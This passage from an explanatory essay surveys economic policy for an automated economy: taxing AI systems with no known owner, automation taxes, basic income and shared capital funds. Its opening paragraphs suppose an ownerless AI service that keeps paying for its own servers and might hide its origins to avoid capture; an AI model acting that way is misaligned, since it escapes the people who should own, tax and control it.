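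An AI system with no known owner is harder to tax. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a tax-filing service that keeps taking payments and paying for its servers after all record of its owner is lost. If it pays no tax, it can undercut services that do. Not paying tax could also create the growth gap in the dilution example, even if everyone saved at the same rate. Suppose every business earns 20 per cent a year on its capital and reinvests whatever it doesn't pay in tax. If earnings are taxed at 50 per cent, businesses with known owners would grow by 10 per cent a year and untaxed, ownerless ones by 20 per cent.

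Fagan's solution comes from old property law. If an AI system can be traced to its maker, the maker should own it and pay the tax. If not, the first person to gain control of it should become the owner, much as someone can claim an abandoned boat. Governments or charities could pay a bounty when taking ownership isn't worth the trouble. The rule would work well for a forgotten newsletter, but an AI system able to hide its origins might also be able to avoid capture.

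### Taxes, transfers and shared capital

Some policies are meant to keep people earning income through wages. In the example with seven firms, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would tax each automated job at $30 a day, which equals the sales that the firm's rivals lose when it automates the job. Each firm would then automate 35 per cent of its jobs. A tax on profits would not change how many jobs a firm automates, because the number that gives the highest profit before tax also gives the highest profit after tax. An unconditional basic income would not change that number either, since it raises sales whether or not a firm lays anyone off.

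If customers' savings count as a benefit, the right tax would be lower than $30. Helping people into new jobs might protect wages better than the tax. If laid-off workers recovered 80 per cent of their pay instead of 30 per cent, the firms' excess automation would fall from 30 percentage points to about 9. But this works only if there are well-paid jobs to move to. The closer the economy gets to Restrepo's prediction, the less any policy can achieve by protecting wages.

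A basic income restores purchasing power directly and leaves people free to choose what to buy, but its value has to keep up with the economy. A fixed payment worth 15 per cent of average income would be worth 1.4 per cent after 25 years of 10 per cent annual growth. Growiec and colleagues suggest tying the payment to income from capital and paying for it with taxes on capital, including computers and robots. They expect a tax on the use of AI models to work for a while but to raise relatively little in the long run, because in their model software becomes plentiful and most income goes to the owners of the scarce hardware it runs on. Capital can also move abroad, so they think countries would probably have to coordinate their taxes.

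Kulveit and colleagues warn that a basic income makes people dependent on the state. Governments funded by oil often pay less attention to their citizens because they don't need tax revenue from them, and a government funded by AI profits might do the same. Norway has large oil revenues and a strong democracy, so this isn't inevitable. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so its example is more encouraging for countries with good institutions than for those without.

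Shared capital would replace lost wages with income that people receive by right. Under universal basic capital, everyone would own a stake in the economy and receive the returns. Restrepo similarly suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land. Growiec and colleagues favour stakes that people can't sell, because otherwise ownership would soon concentrate again. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold theirs for very little.

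Davidson proposes that the government use taxes on AI to give people money that they would have to invest. They could spend only the returns, so they would have an income without needing a new payment each year and would depend less on the state. But if they spent all of their returns, their holdings would stay the same size while other owners reinvested. If total capital grew by 7 per cent a year, their share of it would halve about every ten years. To prevent this, they would have to reinvest part of the returns, or companies would have to keep issuing them new shares.

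Politicians can also interfere with shared capital. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. A stake each person owned directly would be harder to cut, though a government could still tax it.

Shared capital can't replace wages yet. At a 5 per cent return, a fund would need $300 trillion to pay out what American workers now earn, but American households together own roughly $180 trillion. A fund that owned a fixed share of the economy's capital would pay more as income moved from labour to capital, so it could start small relative to wages and still matter later. People could probably win such a share more easily while employers still need their work and governments still need their taxes.
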